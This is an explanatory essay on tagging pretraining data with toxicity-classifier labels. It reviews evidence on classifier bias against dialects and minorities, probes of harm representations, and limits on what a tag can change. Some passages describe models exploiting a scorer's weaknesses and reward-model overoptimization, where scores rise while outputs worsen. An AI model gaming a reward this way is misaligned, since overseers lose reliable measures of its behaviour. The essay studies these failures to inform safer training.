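Gao and colleagues wanted to make pretraining more efficient. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's website address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text.

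They then generated 4,096 samples with the same settings as Korbak and colleagues and scored them with Detoxify. Starting from the Wikipedia address made toxic output several times less likely than in an ordinary model without an address. The address also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, though by less, presumably because its training text contained enough web addresses for it to learn to connect this one with a certain kind of writing.

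Detoxify wasn't used to choose the tags, so the model couldn't have learned Detoxify's quirks from them. But the result doesn't show that the model learned the concept of harm. Wikipedia articles are mostly formal and factual, so a model that has only learned to imitate their style will rarely insult anybody.

The good tag in the toxicity experiment might work in a similar way. The threshold was so strict (0.00056) that the sentences Detoxify passed may have been drier and more formal than the rest of the Pile. A model could then get a low toxicity score by writing formally, without learning much about harm or the particular words Detoxify reacts to. The model's vocabulary was slightly less varied, which fits this explanation but also fits others. Researchers could check by asking readers to rate how formal the samples are, or by giving the model a chatty opening after the good tag and seeing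 whether it stays chatty.

The wording of a tag can matter little. When Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with a random string, the model did just as well on ten standard benchmarks. The strings had no meaning of their own, but they still marked which documents belonged together. A special token for "good" works in much the same way, since the model has to infer its meaning from the texts that follow it. The researchers didn't report whether random strings reduce toxicity as well as real addresses do.

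### Getting more out of the same scorer

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak warns that language models can exploit weaknesses in a scorer when they are trained to maximise its scores. Conditional training carries less of this risk than methods that repeatedly score a model's own output and reward high scores. In conditional training, the scorer grades only existing text, so the model can't try out strange phrases and learn which ones receive undeservedly high scores.

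Scoring a model's samples with the same classifier that tagged its training data therefore shows only whether the model learned to follow the tag. Researchers can use these scores to compare training methods and to find where a model falls short at this. In the Detoxify experiment, the average score of 0.0011 was almost twice the threshold for the good tag, so some samples must have scored above the threshold. The comparison is rough because Detoxify scored whole samples at this stage instead of single sentences, but the model probably hadn't learned the classifier's judgments perfectly.

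The missing figure is the score that a model with the right concept of harm would get. Researchers could estimate it by having people remove the harmful samples from the ordinary model's 4,096 and then averaging Detoxify's scores for the rest. If that average were 0.003, a tagged model with a score of 0.0011 would be avoiding some harmless text as well, which would point to a quirk or a shortcut. If the average were 0.0011 or lower, the tagged model's score would not be evidence of this.

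People could also read the tagged model's samples, since 4,096 short texts are manageable. If the model exactly copied the classifier in the invented corpus, and each sample were one segment long, about 23 samples would be harmful and the classifier would flag none. Several people would need to read each sample, because readers wouldn't always agree on which ones are harmful. Korbak cites two projects in which paid raters judging a language model's output agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

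## Do a toxicity classifier's biases pass into language models?

The most direct evidence comes from two 2021 studies. In both, people read the models' output, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text by and about minorities. The researchers removed training data that a classifier flagged, or steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote, but neither study used pretraining tags. Their results apply to tagging only if tagging passes on bias in the same way.

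### Human ratings of a filtered model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large public collection of web pages. They trained three more models on filtered versions of C4, removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. In some tests they also filtered the output, generating up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a separate classifier scored as clearly harmless.

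The models continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and at least three people judged each continuation. A filtered model's output rarely gets high toxicity scores from Perspective, so the team picked more high-scoring continuations and reweighted the ratings to compensate. Human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, and in general, the methods that lowered the scores most also lowered the ratings most.

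This rules out the worst case, in which a model learns only the classifier's mistakes. It can't show whether the model learned the concept of harm or copied the classifier, because a copy would also avoid the harm that the classifier detects.

### What still scored high

The continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 are more informative. Raters found far fewer of them toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger filtering until most were false alarms. A model that had learned to copy Perspective's judgments exactly would have avoided these false alarms as thoroughly as real insults. Instead, the real insults disappeared faster, which is some evidence that the models learned the concept of harm.

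But the filter may never have removed the text that causes these false alarms. Perspective scored whole documents for filtering and much shorter texts for the evaluation, so one word could raise a continuation's score without getting a long web page removed. The published examples fit this explanation. In one set of seven, five harmless passages on topics such as beer, truffle oil and the double bass scored between 0.87 and 0.95, and each contains a word like "spiciness" or "spiccato" (a bowing technique), whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur.

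Perspective's scores also matched human opinion less closely. Across individual continuations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 with the strictest filter and 0.17 when the team also filtered the output, though adding a third method brought it back to 0.49. Still, these figures give little reason to expect that the correlation of 0.97 cited by Prabhumoye and colleagues holds for text from models that Perspective has already shaped.

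Many of the remaining high scores went to text about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These are shares of a shrinking total. If flagged continuations had fallen from 1,000 to 100, those mentioning "gay" would have fallen from 41 to 30, so filtering would have removed other flagged text much more effectively. One of the researchers read 50 of these mentions at random and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

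### Text by and about minorities

A model usually predicts a kind of text worse when it trains on less of it. Welbl and colleagues found that their strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 34% on those it scored as most toxic. The larger increase on toxic text is intended, but the bias shows in text that has no particular reason to be toxic, such as Wikipedia sentences about actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among sentences about four American ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

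The team also tested tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model already predicted the African-American English tweets worse (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), probably because C4 contains so little of the dialect. Filtering widened the gap. Some of these tweets may be toxic, so they are a less clean test than the Wikipedia sentences.

The researchers then used the tweets as prompts. The table shows how Perspective and human raters scored the continuations. Perspective's figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5, while the human figure is an average rating from 0 to 1, so the figures can be compared between dialects but not between Perspective and the raters.

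| Model and judge | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, Perspective | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Strictest filter, Perspective | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unfiltered, people | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, people | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the model as more toxic when it was prompted in African-American English, both before and after filtering. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects, but they judged only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, and the standard errors were as large as 0.04, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, a developer who relied on Perspective would have seen a gap that the raters didn't find, and might have responded with an even stricter filter.

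Loss has a weakness of its own as a measure of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by no more than

ln(1/ε) / n

Suppose a filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts that mention a female actor. A model trained on the filtered text would almost never write about actresses, yet its loss would rise by at most 0.18 per token on a 100-token text about an actress, and by at most 0.018 on a 1,000-token text. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a model with a small gap may still be biased.

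### Four ways to detoxify a model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, started from GPT-2 medium, a finished model, and tested four methods:

- extra training on harmless comments
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations while it writes
- GeDi, which reweights each possible next word using a second language model
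- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

All four methods relied on CivilComments, the collection of comments that people had labelled. The first method used those labels directly, so a bias in the labels or in the choice of comments could reach the language model without a classifier.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Loss therefore rose by about one bit per token on the white-aligned tweets and two bits per token on the tweets that mention minority identities.

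Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English. The test tweets came in pairs that gave the same message in each dialect, so a difference in topic can't explain the result. Stronger steering widened the gap. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for white-aligned English without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting in the comparison. The second figure probably reflects a general breakdown as well as bias, since GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite.

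The methods were trained on news-site comments but tested on tweets. Tweets in African-American English may differ more from those comments than other tweets do, which would exaggerate the bias. However, Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless, so the test left out the harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags. The methods probably handle those tweets worst, so leaving them out would understate the bias.

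Crowdworkers also compared each method's continuations with those of the original GPT-2. They found the detoxified text less toxic but usually less fluent. Its quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English, and the models tended to change the subject. Raters judged GeDi's continuation more relevant than GPT-2's half as often for African-American English prompts as for white-aligned ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were 50 prompts per dialect, but quality fell on every measure.

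Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to spurious correlations. In the labelled comments, toxicity correlates with dialect and with words for minorities, so a method that steers a model away from toxicity also steers it away from the other two. They expect the same bias in other methods of controlling generated text, including conditional models such as *CTRL*.

### More recent evidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that filters treat groups differently, though the studies examined the data and not the models trained on it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13, including the toxicity filters, were more likely to remove African-American English than white-aligned English. The type of text also mattered, since most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of African-American speech than tweets or hip hop lyrics.

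*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are classifiers that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. All three guardrails and a filter that looks for sexual words flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but a filter based on a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. That isn't a false-alarm rate for the web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because the students were weighing the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, not judging whether it was toxic.

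Other findings weaken the case that these biases pass into language models. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that Perspective, at a lenient threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions of named people, whether they were Western men, Western women, or men or women from postcolonial backgrounds. Two other toxicity classifiers removed mentions of Western women three or four times as often as mentions of Western men, but still removed less than 1% of the mentions of Western women. A language model would probably learn little from differences this small.

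The threshold may explain much of the contrast with Welbl and colleagues, who used cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.2. They note that moderators are advised to use 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias focused on high scores. Korbak and colleagues used a different scorer for their toxicity tags, but their threshold was even stricter, which makes the tags closer to the 2021 filters in this respect.

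Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found that filtering can even reduce one kind of bias. They trained small models that fill in hidden words on about 100 million words of text. For one version, they removed the 3.4% of sentences that Detoxify or a hate speech classifier had flagged. That model was less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences to versions that contradict the stereotype. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt general performance just as much but didn't reduce the bias as much, so the improvement came from removing the flagged text.

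This is consistent with the 2021 results. Sentences that insult a group often contain stereotypes about it, so removing them could weaken a model's stereotypes even while the filter's false alarms remove ordinary text by and about that group. Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes but not how well their models handled dialect. Still, their finding means "bias" is too broad a word for what a classifier passes on.

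### Filtering removes text, tagging relabels it

With the same classifier and threshold, an ideal learner trained on filtered text would write just what an ideal tagged model writes after the good tag. If the classifier passes a group's text less often than other text, both models write less of it, by the factor

p(group | good) / p(group) = P(good | group) / P(good)

Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets from Welbl and colleagues above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned English tweets. If the remaining 72.1% and 84.6% were tagged good, African-American English would be about 15% rarer relative to white-aligned English among the good tweets than in the original collection (0.721 / 0.846 ≈ 0.85). Some of that reduction could reflect real toxicity, but either model would reproduce the part due to false alarms in its output.

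So the prediction of Xu and colleagues should hold for what a tagged model writes after the good tag, but not necessarily for what it can understand. If the classifier flags a harmless sentence about gay people, filtering deletes it, while tagging keeps it under the bad tag, where the model still learns to predict it. The difficulty comes when somebody writes to the model in African-American English and the developer's software puts the good tag in front, because a biased classifier makes that combination rarer in training than it should be. The model might follow the dialect of the prompt, or it might change the subject, as the detoxified GPT-2 models did.

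The experiments of Prabhumoye and colleagues give only mixed support to the idea that tagging preserves understanding better than filtering. In one comparison, English tags improved recognition of offensive text by 1.3%, while filtering improved it by 2.5%. With 8.3 billion parameters, tagging improved it by 12.7% and filtering by 11.5%. In these comparisons, the researchers replaced the filtered samples with harmless ones. When they removed whole documents without replacing them, the filtered model became 8% worse at the task. They acknowledge that Perspective's bias against marginalised groups could affect their tags, but their main experiments don't test for it.

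People have rated the output of one kind of tagged model, though it was trained on tags only after pretraining. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue a set of openings, sorted the continuations into five levels by Perspective score, and trained the model with a different tag for each level. They then repeated the process, using the tag for the least toxic level to generate new text. As scored by Perspective, the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 3.5%. In side-by-side comparisons, people rated the tagged model's text as less toxic in 21% of cases and the original model's in 7%.

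The tagged model's advantage over a simpler method depended on whether Perspective or people judged the text. Another GPT-2 model, given extra training on harmless text, had a rate of 36% on the same Perspective measure, ten times the tagged model's. But when people compared the two models, they tied, with each judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons. On openings from a creative-writing collection, people judged the tagged model less toxic in 16% of comparisons and the other model in 10%. Perspective's figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while people compared single ones, so they may have had trouble noticing a real advantage. One would also expect a tie if part of the improvement came from satisfying Perspective in ways that don't matter to readers. Lu and colleagues state that their models inherit Perspective's biases, but they didn't measure how much.

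No published experiment seems to have tested the prediction on a model pretrained with tags. The paired tweets would make a good test, provided that people rather than Perspective decide which ones are harmless. Researchers could measure the tagged model's loss on each tweet after the good tag and after the bad one. If the good tag raised the loss on the African-American English version but not on the white-aligned version, the model would have associated the tag with the dialect. Comparing the tagged model with a filtered model trained on the same corpus would show whether keeping the flagged text had helped. People would still need to read the continuations, because a model can avoid a dialect almost completely with little change in its loss.

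## What do probes of the model's internal states show?

A model that writes polite contempt after the good tag may still represent that text internally as an insult. Its output can't show whether it does, so researchers train probes on its activations. They have found that models' activations contain a good deal of information about harm, and that tags can make this information easier to read. It is harder to find out whether the tag itself follows the concept of harm or the classifier.

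### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe for harm, a researcher runs labelled texts through a finished model, without training the model further, and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Each text becomes a list of numbers, h. The researcher then fits one weight for each number (together called w) and a constant, b, so that this formula comes as close as possible to the labels:

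P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. The probe's score is its accuracy or AUC on texts not used to fit it. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for harmless texts from the average for harmful ones and uses the difference as w. Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe rates a text as more harmful the further its activations lie along that direction.

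Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

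The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*. Even the linear probe, with a gap of 26 points, memorised many words. That is a serious weakness in a harm probe, because a probe that only detects which words a text contains can appear to detect harm. Small differences in accuracy can also mislead. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer merely made words easier to identify.

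### Why high accuracy can mislead

A probe learns to repeat the errors in its labels. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained probes on a small Google model and counted a reply as toxic when an automatic classifier scored it at 0.5 or more, so a probe that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce all of the classifier's false positives and false negatives.

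A probe is itself a classifier, so it can learn a shortcut even when its labels are accurate. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but at most 44% accurate, and sometimes close to 0%, on harmful requests from two other datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets.

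The team then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes recognised most of the requests as harmless, so they had been relying heavily on phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with violent words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is the same mistake as flagging "Kill the heat". These results describe what the probes learned, and the models may still represent harm in a way that a probe trained on better-chosen texts would find.

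In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace used probes to look for seven kinds of harm at 39 saved stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The probes had an AUC of about 0.9 or more from the earliest stages, when the network's weights were still almost random. Such a network can't have a concept of harm, but its activations still differ from word to word, which was probably enough for the probes to separate the texts.

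When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, the early AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 and then gradually rose with training. When Maruyama and Pace compared harmful prompts with the harmless versions that Wang and colleagues had made, the AUC started near chance and rose more steadily. This rise is better evidence that OLMo learned something about harm than the original AUC of 0.9. In a control where Maruyama and Pace randomly swapped the labels, the AUC averaged 0.51 over 20 runs, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But single runs on the later stages could score very high or very low, so one control run isn't enough.

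A probe can also find information that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, roughly as well as it could in a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with.

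*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes a remedy, which is to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. Maruyama and Pace did this by adding their harm directions to the finished OLMo's activations. Directions from the earliest stages made the output incoherent or changed it unpredictably, despite their high AUC. Directions from later stages made the model refuse requests more or less often, as expected, though refusing is only a rough sign of what the model represents as harmful.

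A low AUC can also be misleading. Wehner and Fritz trained their model to prefer replies that the toxicity classifier scored as less toxic, which reduced toxic replies from 23% to 11%. New probes then had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.926 when a probe, rather than the classifier, had chosen the preferred replies. The experiment was run only once, but it suggests that a model can learn to produce replies that a classifier scores as less toxic while the classifier's scores become harder to predict from the model's activations.

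### Exposure to toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how keeping untagged harmful text in the corpus affects a model's activations. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, raising the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

The team then trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The probes used 8,960 *ToxiGen* texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. On average, they were more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the one trained with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. More heads also reached high accuracy in the model trained with 4chan data.

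The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on a classifier's labels. Most of *ToxiGen*'s harmful sentences contain no slurs, so the probes couldn't rely on obvious words. However, the model with 4chan had trained on about 28% more text overall. The interval also seems to reflect differences between attention heads, so it may not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

Li and colleagues explain the gain with a toy model. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so some overlap. The team defined a feature's *entanglement* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

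entanglement of feature i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other features j

Each v is a vector of length 1, so the value is 0 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies on the same line as another. The toy network learned 12 features in four dimensions, so their average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples brought their entanglement closer to the average.

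By analogy, a model that has processed little abuse might represent it in nearly the same direction as informal writing. A probe would then fail to distinguish the two, and steering the model away from abuse would also make its writing more formal. Li and colleagues found that exposure to toxic text in training made steering easier. Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the model trained on none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 out of 100 on *ToxiGen* prompts. After weak steering through 30 attention heads, it scored 16.3, against 36.3 for the other model. These scores come from Perspective, so they have the weaknesses of any result that relies on it.

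The experiment suggests that a model represents toxicity more clearly when harmful text stays in the corpus, which supports part of the case for tagging. It can't show whether a model would learn to associate a tag with toxicity or with the classifier's quirks.

### Tags from the beginning or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when a model first received the rewritten passages, refusals and warning tokens of *Safety Pretraining*. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the interventions from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens before receiving them, and another trained on safe text throughout. The team also repeated the experiment without the warning tokens.

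Each model had its own linear probe, fitted to the final layer's activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts. Without the warning tokens, an earlier start made safe and unsafe texts slightly easier to separate. The effect was larger with the tokens, and the model that had them from the start had the highest AUC. Probes of the first and middle layers showed similar trends but separated the texts less well.

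The probe can't show whether the models learned the concept of harm or the taggers' quirks, because its labels were GPT-4o-mini's safety scores, the same kind of scores used as the reference for the taggers. If GPT-4o-mini and the taggers shared an error, a model that copied it would be marked correct.

Another problem is that a probe of the final layer should get a high AUC on any model that learned the tags well, including one that copied all their errors. A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activations by a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, including the warning token. A model that has learned to predict warnings therefore already has something close to a linear probe for the taggers' verdicts at that layer.

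The model whose activations separated safe and harmful text most cleanly also wasn't always the safest. That model, which had the interventions from the beginning, did best on most tests with SafeBeam, which uses the warning forecasts. With ordinary decoding, which makes no special use of the separation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were safer, both straight after pretraining and after instruction training. After further training on mathematics, the 20% start did best. Even with SafeBeam, the later starts did better against jailbreaks that a search program had optimised for each model.

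Sam and colleagues suggest that starting the interventions early helps SafeBeam by giving the model more practice at linking the warning token to unsafe text. They also suggest that early interventions could teach shallow rules, while a model that already has stable concepts might connect the interventions to those. If so, a later tag would be more likely to attach to the concept of harm. This would fit the results of Warstadt and colleagues, whose models favoured surface rules when they had little pretraining. But the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that started 60% of the way through training had only 240 billion tokens with the interventions, compared with 600 billion for the earliest start. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity.

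A tag in front of the text may affect the activations differently, because the model doesn't have to infer what the tag provides. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial sentences from 32 possible grammars. Half of the sentences had tags in front that gave some or all of the grammar's rules. On untagged sentences, probes of the models trained with detailed tags identified the grammar at about the rate of chance after five tokens, much worse than probes of a model trained without tags. By 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

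*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) found a more favourable result on real web text. Probes could read a document's topic better in a model trained with automatic quality scores in front of documents than in a model trained without tags. The paper probed up to 100 tokens of each document, so the two results are compatible. Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences, which are often much shorter. Probing their model on isolated sentences might reveal less information about harm than probing an untagged model, even though the tag works.

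### The tag's probability as a read-out

No probe is needed to measure the probability that a model trained on tags gives to the bad tag. In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley proposes recording this probability before the software sets it to zero. With a tag for deceit, for example, a developer could check after each token how likely the model was to begin a deceitful passage, and whether a user's prompt had made one more likely.

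If the model generalises beyond its classifier, as Dearnaley hopes, the reading would also rise for some harm that the classifier misses. This is less likely when the classifier's errors follow a pattern. Dearnaley acknowledges that the method has the known weaknesses of classifiers, including vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. The method also probably wouldn't cover new kinds of bad behaviour invented by an AI far more capable than people.

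The same essay suggests having the model retag a sample of its training text and comparing the result with the classifier's tags. This takes little effort, but where the tags differ, either could be right, so people would need to read those texts and decide. If they sided with the model on 80 out of 100, the model would have corrected more errors than it introduced. They would also need to read some texts on which the tags agreed, because a polite insult that both the model and the classifier tagged as harmless would not appear among the differences.

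### Holding the concept and tying the tag to it

Even if a probe shows that a model represents the concept of harm, the tag may still track the classifier's output. People who rely on the tag have more reason to care about what it tracks than about what the model represents.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately produced a similar split in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". In one task, Bob called a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The team fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using only examples where the two characters' answers differed. The probes usually tracked the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. Probes of the middle layers did this best,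 while probes of later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

The comparison with tagging is imperfect because these models received correct labels whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, whereas a model trained on a classifier's tags never receives corrected ones. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a study of factual questions, found that most disagreements between a model's output and a probe occurred when one or the other was uncertain. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the model "knew" the right answer.

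A test of a tag-trained model could start with 1,000 texts that careful readers judge harmful and 1,000 that they judge harmless, with the classifier flagging half of each group. The readers' and the classifier's verdicts would then be uncorrelated. A probe trained only on texts where the two disagree could read the classifier's verdict, reverse it and appear to detect harm perfectly.

The researcher would fit one probe to the readers' verdicts and another to the classifier's, using a middle layer to keep away from the final next-token prediction. The test texts should contain quirks and vocabulary that the training texts lack. The researcher would then score the first probe and the model's tag probability against the readers' verdicts, on only the test texts in the disagreement set. An AUC near 1 means agreement with the readers, and one near 0 means agreement with the classifier.

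| Probe for the readers' verdicts | Tag probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The model holds the concept, and the tag follows it |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The model holds the concept, but the tag follows the classifier |
| 0.5 or lower | Near 0 | The probe finds no concept, and the tag follows the classifier |
| 0.5 or lower | Near 1 | The probe missed information that the tag uses |

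Researchers should also run the same probes on a network with random weights, to show how well words alone can separate the texts, and on an untagged model trained on the same corpus. If the probes recover the readers' verdicts as easily from the untagged model as from the tagged one, the tags probably didn't teach the concept of harm.

No published study seems to have run this test on a model pretrained with harm tags. A researcher could extend it by taking a polite insult that the classifier passes and shifting the model's activations on it along the first probe's direction, after removing any overlap with the second probe's direction. If the probability of the bad tag rises, the tag depends at least partly on what the model represents as harmful. If it barely changes, but an equally large shift along the second probe's direction raises it, the tag is probably tied to the classifier's verdict.

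## Does steering by the tag make the classifier's blind spots matter more?

A blind spot is a kind of harm that a classifier regularly misses. When a model starts from the good tag, such harm becomes more frequent in its output, because the tag removes flagged text and some of the text that replaces it is harm the classifier misses. The increase is tiny for typical web text, but it can be large after a hostile prompt and larger still when software repeatedly selects among a model's drafts.

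### The limit on a single tag

For an ideal learner, Bayes' rule makes the frequency of a text after the good tag equal to P(good | text) × p(text) / P(good). The first factor is a probability and can't exceed 1, which gives a limit:

p(text | good) ≤ p(text) / P(good)

The classifier in the invented corpus tags 97.6% of segments good, so any kind of text can be at most 2.5% more frequent among those segments than in the whole corpus (1/0.976 ≈ 1.025). The veiled harm that this classifier misses makes up 0.480% of all segments and 0.492% of those tagged good.

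A more selective tag has a higher limit. If a developer tags only the best-scoring 1% of the corpus as good, every segment in that 1% becomes a hundred times as frequent after the tag as it is in the whole corpus. Suppose the classifier gives its best scores to gushing politeness, and one segment in 10,000 is an insult in that style, like the one to the job applicant. After the good tag, the model would write such an insult once in every hundred segments.

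A strict threshold isn't always worse, though. If it removes misses faster than harmless text, the harm rate after the good tag still falls.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the same limit for a proposed AI design called a quantilizer. A quantilizer takes possible actions from a distribution the designer trusts, such as what a person might do, ranks them by how useful they seem, and picks at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the design, showed that picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times the expected harm of drawing from the distribution directly. A tag for the best-scoring 1% of a corpus works like a quantilizer for text, with the corpus as the trusted distribution, so the guarantee gives little protection if the corpus is already full of harm.

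### What a hostile prompt changes

After a prompt, the limit is 1/P(good | prompt), which depends on the possible continuations. Suppose a user pastes in the start of an abusive thread, and 90% of an ordinary model's continuations would be overt harm, which the classifier flags. Another 6% would be veiled harm, which it misses, and 4% would be harmless text, which it passes. P(good | prompt) is then 10%, so a continuation can become up to ten times as frequent.

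| Continuation | Ordinary model | After the good tag |
|---|---|---|
| Overt harm | 90% | 0% |
| Veiled harm | 6% | 60% |
| Harmless | 4% | 40% |

The tag lowered the total harm rate from 96% to 60%, but veiled harm is ten times as common as before. Using the same classifier as a final check on the output won't remove any of the veiled harm.

The ratio of veiled harm to harmless text is 6 to 4 both before and after the good tag is added. When a classifier gives fixed yes-or-no verdicts, the tag doesn't change the ratio between any two texts the classifier passes, because the formula divides both frequencies by the same number. The tag therefore doesn't favour the classifier's misses over harmless text. If the prompt had produced 6% veiled harm and 60% harmless text without the tag, only 9% of the output with the tag would have been harmful.

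Hostile prompts also test what a model has learned more efficiently. Without a prompt, a model that copied the invented classifier exactly would write harmful text in 0.56% of segments, so readers would need hundreds of samples to find a few cases. With this prompt, about six in ten samples would be harmful, while a model that had learned the concept of harm would produce none. A real model may match neither, because it has few relevant examples to learn from. If the training text contained 1,000 openings like this one, only about 100 would continue with a passage tagged good.

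### Training a model to raise its score

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. This training does change the ratio between the probabilities of two acceptable texts. If the reward model scores polite contempt slightly higher than plain kindness, training can keep shifting probability towards contempt, with no fixed limit on how far the ratio moves. Too much of this training leads to *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

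Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

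They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, it followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

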